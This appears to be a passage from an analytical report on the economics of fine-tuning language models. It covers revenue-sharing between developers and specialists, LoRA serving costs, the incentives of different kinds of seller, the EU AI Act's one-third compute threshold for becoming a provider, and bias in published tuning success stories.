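1. The two companies agree that the developer will receive a share $\delta$ of the revenue.
2. The developer builds a general model with performance $a_0$, at a cost of $c_0 a_0^2$.
3. The specialist improves it to $a_1$, at a cost of $c_1 (a_1 - a_0)^2$.

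Revenue equals the final performance $a_1$. Each company invests until a little more performance would cost it as much as its share would bring in, which gives

$$a_0 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0}, \qquad a_1 - a_0 = \frac{1-\delta}{2c_1}.$$

Take $c_0 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0.5$, so that the specialist can improve the product more cheaply than the developer can.

| Developer's share of revenue | Final performance | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
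|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 33% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A developer that could dictate the terms would take two thirds. If it took everything, the specialist would do no work and the developer would earn less. The two companies together would earn the most if the developer took one third, so customers get a worse product when the developer sets the terms, with a quality of 0.67 instead of 0.83.

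With these cost functions, an all-powerful developer shares revenue with the specialist only while the specialist's costs are lower than its own, and otherwise keeps all of it. OpenAI's decision to sell its own version of a model for lawyers fits this pattern, although nobody outside the companies knows how OpenAI's costs compare with Harvey's.

Laufer and colleagues also allow for many specialists and sort them into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market. A specialist with low enough fixed costs contributes if the first bit of extra work brings in more than it costs. A company with valuable private documents might pass this test while a competitor with the same customers but no such documents fails it, so the two could be right to make different choices about tuning.

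The game leaves out two features of the real market. Developers mostly charge by the token and can change their prices after a customer has built its product, whereas the companies in the game agree on a split beforehand. Harvey could also turn to an open-weight model, but the specialist in the game has no other supplier.

### Why does one shared model cost less to run?

Bergemann and colleagues assume that fine-tuning doesn't change the cost of running a model, because it doesn't make the model larger. The computation per token does stay the same, but a seller's costs also depend on how busy its chips are.

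To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use a single reading to write one token for each of many customers, which engineers call batching. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. To write one token for each of 100 customers, the chips read 14 gigabytes if the customers share the model, but 1,400 gigabytes if each has a fully tuned copy. They also need room to hold all the copies, including copies that are not in use.

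LoRA avoids most of this waste, but only if the seller keeps the add-ons separate. As *CaraServe* (2024) explains, merging each add-on into the original weights creates a complete copy per customer and loses the benefit of batching. The alternative is to run everyone's request through the shared weights, calculate each customer's small correction separately and add the two results. A rank-16 add-on is about 0.8% of the size of the matrices it modifies, or roughly 0.11 gigabytes in this example. The chips then read about 25 gigabytes for the 100 tokens, much closer to 14 than to 1,400. (This ignores the memory that each conversation takes up.)

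*Punica* (2023) describes a system that works this way. Every chip holds the shared model, so starting a new customer's version requires loading only two small matrices for each layer it modifies. The system sends requests to chips that are already busy and periodically moves work to free up others. *S-LoRA* (2023) extended the idea to serve thousands of add-ons from one machine. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), it did so by managing the add-ons and the memory for ongoing conversations in a single pool.

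Some extra cost remains. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that software can't combine different customers' add-ons into the one large multiplication it uses for the shared weights. The method also doesn't help a company like Thomson Reuters, which changed all the weights of its model. The shared model also needs enough traffic, which becomes a problem when most customers have moved to a newer one. Serving costs therefore give a developer a good reason to avoid fully tuned copies and old models, but only a weak reason to refuse LoRA on a popular new one.

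### What each kind of seller gains

The table sets out which techniques a seller would promote if it cared only about its own income.

| Seller | Earns mainly from | Gains from promoting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer, such as OpenAI | Tokens | General-purpose models with long prompts, documents and tools |
| Cloud provider, such as Microsoft | Rented computing power and model sales | Any technique that customers use on its machines |
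| Open-weight developer, such as Moonshot AI | Hosted use and licences | Tuning of its own models |
| Tuning service, such as Thinking Machines Lab | Training jobs and hosting | Tuning of any model it hosts |
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | Chips | More companies training and running models |
| Application company, such as Harvey | Subscriptions | A model of its own that customers can't get elsewhere |

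Nvidia's incentives are nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. When many companies each run their own model, some of their chips sit idle, which costs developers money but means more sales for a chip maker. Nvidia's free models and its research on longer RL runs fit this incentive, though they also help people who don't buy more chips as a result.

Closed developers have commercial reasons both for and against promoting fine-tuning. Tuning ties customers to the developer because the tuned weights stay on its machines. When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose the versions they tuned from it, as Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned. They can take their examples to another company, but they have to pay for new training and repeat their tests. Prompts are easier to move between models, as the transfer of GEPA's prompts showed. Tuning also shows the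 developer its customers' best examples and grading rules, which OpenAI valued enough to halve its price for RL customers who shared them.

Lock-in and data give OpenAI reasons to keep selling fine-tuning, while serving costs and easy upgrades give it reasons to stop. Anyone who attributes the withdrawal to incentives has to say which of these mattered more, because incentives could equally explain a decision to continue.

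For application companies, the main attractions are independence and protection from competitors. When OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, it gave eleven weeks' notice, the most the contract allowed, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Other customers could see from this how little time they might have to replace a supplier.

In Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks, argues that competitors can now use coding agents to copy an application from a screenshot, so a company needs something harder to copy, such as a model trained on its own data. Her company sells the training, so she benefits if application companies believe this. The argument is plausible where the data are really private, but a model's answers can reveal part of what it learned, as imitating ChatGPT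 on narrow tasks showed.

### When does a tuned model make its owner a provider?

Regulation could add to the cost of tuning, though in Europe it has so far had little effect on ordinary projects. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if

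$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation that the training took.

For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Thomson Reuters continued Qwen3.5's pre-training on 200 billion tokens. Leaving aside its later tuning, the company would cross the threshold only if Alibaba had trained the original model on fewer than 600 billion. Today's large models are trained on far more than that, and pre-training alone used 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold for now.

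If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the law treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for the rest. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a 30-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens takes $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, just above the lower limit of $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The same project might therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on what the original developer has disclosed.

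Anyone who modifies a model enough to cross the threshold usually has to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, they also have to notify the Commission, and to assess and reduce that risk.

The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer tunes the model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, later tuning by the original developer never creates a new model, however much computation it uses. The advantage to the developer is limited, since it already has all the duties of a provider.

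A more serious weakness is that computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned a general model into R1 with about 5% more GPU time. A customer that did the same to another company's model would stay far below the one-third threshold, even though it had greatly changed what the model can do.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A European company therefore has a small extra reason to tune an existing model instead of pre-training one, and hardly any reason to avoid ordinary tuning. The rule probably doesn't explain OpenAI's withdrawal.

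### Where interest and merit predict different things

If companies chose which techniques to promote only on technical merit, sellers of the same model would give similar advice and change it when models changed. Advice based only on commercial interest would depend on how each seller makes money, and would change only when its business did. Five cases allow some comparison of these two patterns.

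| Case | Interest predicts | Merit predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI on the same OpenAI models | Different advice | Similar advice | Microsoft expanded tuning while OpenAI closed it |
| OpenAI's customers with tuned models | Keep them tied in | Drop tuning where prompts are enough | OpenAI dropped tuning for every task |
| Harvey's own model | Keep trying to own one | Tune only when it brings a lasting gain | Harvey gave up tuning, then returned to it |
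| Thomson Reuters' use of its model | Use it wherever possible | Use it where it does well | It handles 5–10% of the model use in CoCounsel |
| General models made by Databricks and ServiceNow | Keep control of a model | Stop if others do it better or more cheaply | Both gave up |

The disagreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best evidence that commercial incentives matter, because the companies offered some of the same models but had different businesses. Google's case also supports this. Like OpenAI, it develops closed models, but it also runs a cloud business, and it still let customers tune Gemini in May 2026. However, a pattern among three companies is only suggestive, and differences in how many chips they have to spare could also explain it.

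OpenAI's treatment of customers with tuned models is evidence against lock-in as its main motive, but technical merit alone doesn't explain its decisions either. If OpenAI had considered only merit, it would have kept offering fine-tuning for tasks that still need it, such as classification by unwritten conventions, and let customers try it on newer models.

Harvey is the strongest example of a company choosing techniques on their merits. It always had an interest in owning a model, but its decisions followed the quality of the models available. However, its bills had also risen steeply by the time it returned to fine-tuning, so the change in technology may not have been the only reason.

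Some companies that wanted their own AI models have stopped developing them. Forrester, a research firm, reports that the data company Databricks stopped work on its general-purpose model, DBRX, because the costs stayed too high. ServiceNow, which sells business software, stopped updating its own model and now supports other companies' models.

Sellers sometimes give advice that goes against their own interest, and it deserves more weight than advice that serves it. Lin Qiao of Fireworks tells companies to begin with prompts and retrieval, and to tune only after they have found a product that customers want. Fireworks loses little revenue this way, however, since companies at that stage would be small customers. Thomson Reuters published scores on law in which GLM-5.2 nearly matched its own model. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells tuning, published evidence that small add-ons are often enough,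 which makes it harder to charge for anything more expensive.

OpenAI advertised tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo as a substitute for its more expensive GPT-4. The company gave up less revenue by doing this than it might seem, because it charged several times the normal GPT-3.5 Turbo price for input to the tuned version.

### How interest shapes the evidence

Most published success stories come from companies with something to sell, and they choose which stories to publish. Suppose 20 customers tune a model, none of the tuned models is better than the original, and chance moves each measured gain by about four points. On average, the best of the 20 will still appear to have gained seven or eight points. If the company advertises only that result, readers will see a solid improvement that isn't real. Tuning often does produce real gains, but published successes alone can't show how large the typical gain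 is.

The Sequoia event where Lin Qiao spoke had the same problem. When the host asked who in the room did post-training, a good number of people raised their hands. But Sequoia invests in application companies and had named the event "Own Your Intelligence", so the audience was hardly representative of businesses in general. Forrester calls the flow of new tuned models from most large companies "a relative trickle", even though it argues that the time for such models has come and invites its clients to book a session about them.

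Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* reports that more than 25 start-ups now sell tools and services for tuning with RL, and that specialised models gained 10 to 30 percentage points on well-defined tasks "in examples described to me". The results on relation extraction showed that gains of that size are possible, but the article doesn't name the tests or the comparison models.

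The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of examples. *LoRA Land* (2024) claims in its subtitle that 310 tuned models "rival GPT-4". Its demonstration ran 25 of them on a single Nvidia A100 chip and appeared on the website of Predibase, a company that sold tuning and hosting. Running so many models on one chip is a useful engineering result. Whether the tuned models rival GPT-4 depends on the tasks and on how much effort went into GPT-4's prompts, and a company that sells tuning has little reason to spend weeks improving those prompts.

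Claims about cost are even easier to misread. Qiao says post-training can cut costs five- to tenfold, but Harvey's costs per task suggest that most of such a saving comes from no longer using an expensive closed model.

Figures also change meaning as writers repeat them. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, repeats the article's claim that a tuned legal model matched a leading one at an eleventh of the cost. CMS takes this to mean the cost of training, but such comparisons usually concern the cost of running the models. The article's other example is a hedge fund whose tuned model reportedly made almost 30% fewer errors at a fourteenth of the cost. The model's advantage came from private information and professional judgement, which makes a lasting lead more plausible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

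Funding matters less when anyone can check the result. The researchers who built *S-LoRA* received gifts from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, among others, all of which could gain from cheaper model serving. But other engineers can measure how fast such a system runs on their own machines.

Closed developers leave much of the most useful evidence unpublished. Bergemann and colleagues note that neither the details of the leading models nor the terms of private contracts are public. OpenAI hasn't released the results of its private trial of RL on GPT-5, or said what tuned models cost it to serve. Because customers can't tune GPT-6 Astra, no outsider can compare it with a tuned version of itself. Researchers instead compare a small tuned model with a large untuned one, so both size and tuning differ, as they did in the comparison of BERT with GPT-3. Large open-weight models such as Kimi K3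 now let researchers compare tuned and untuned versions of the same model, but so far most of the companies that have published such a comparison sell either the tuned model or the tuning.
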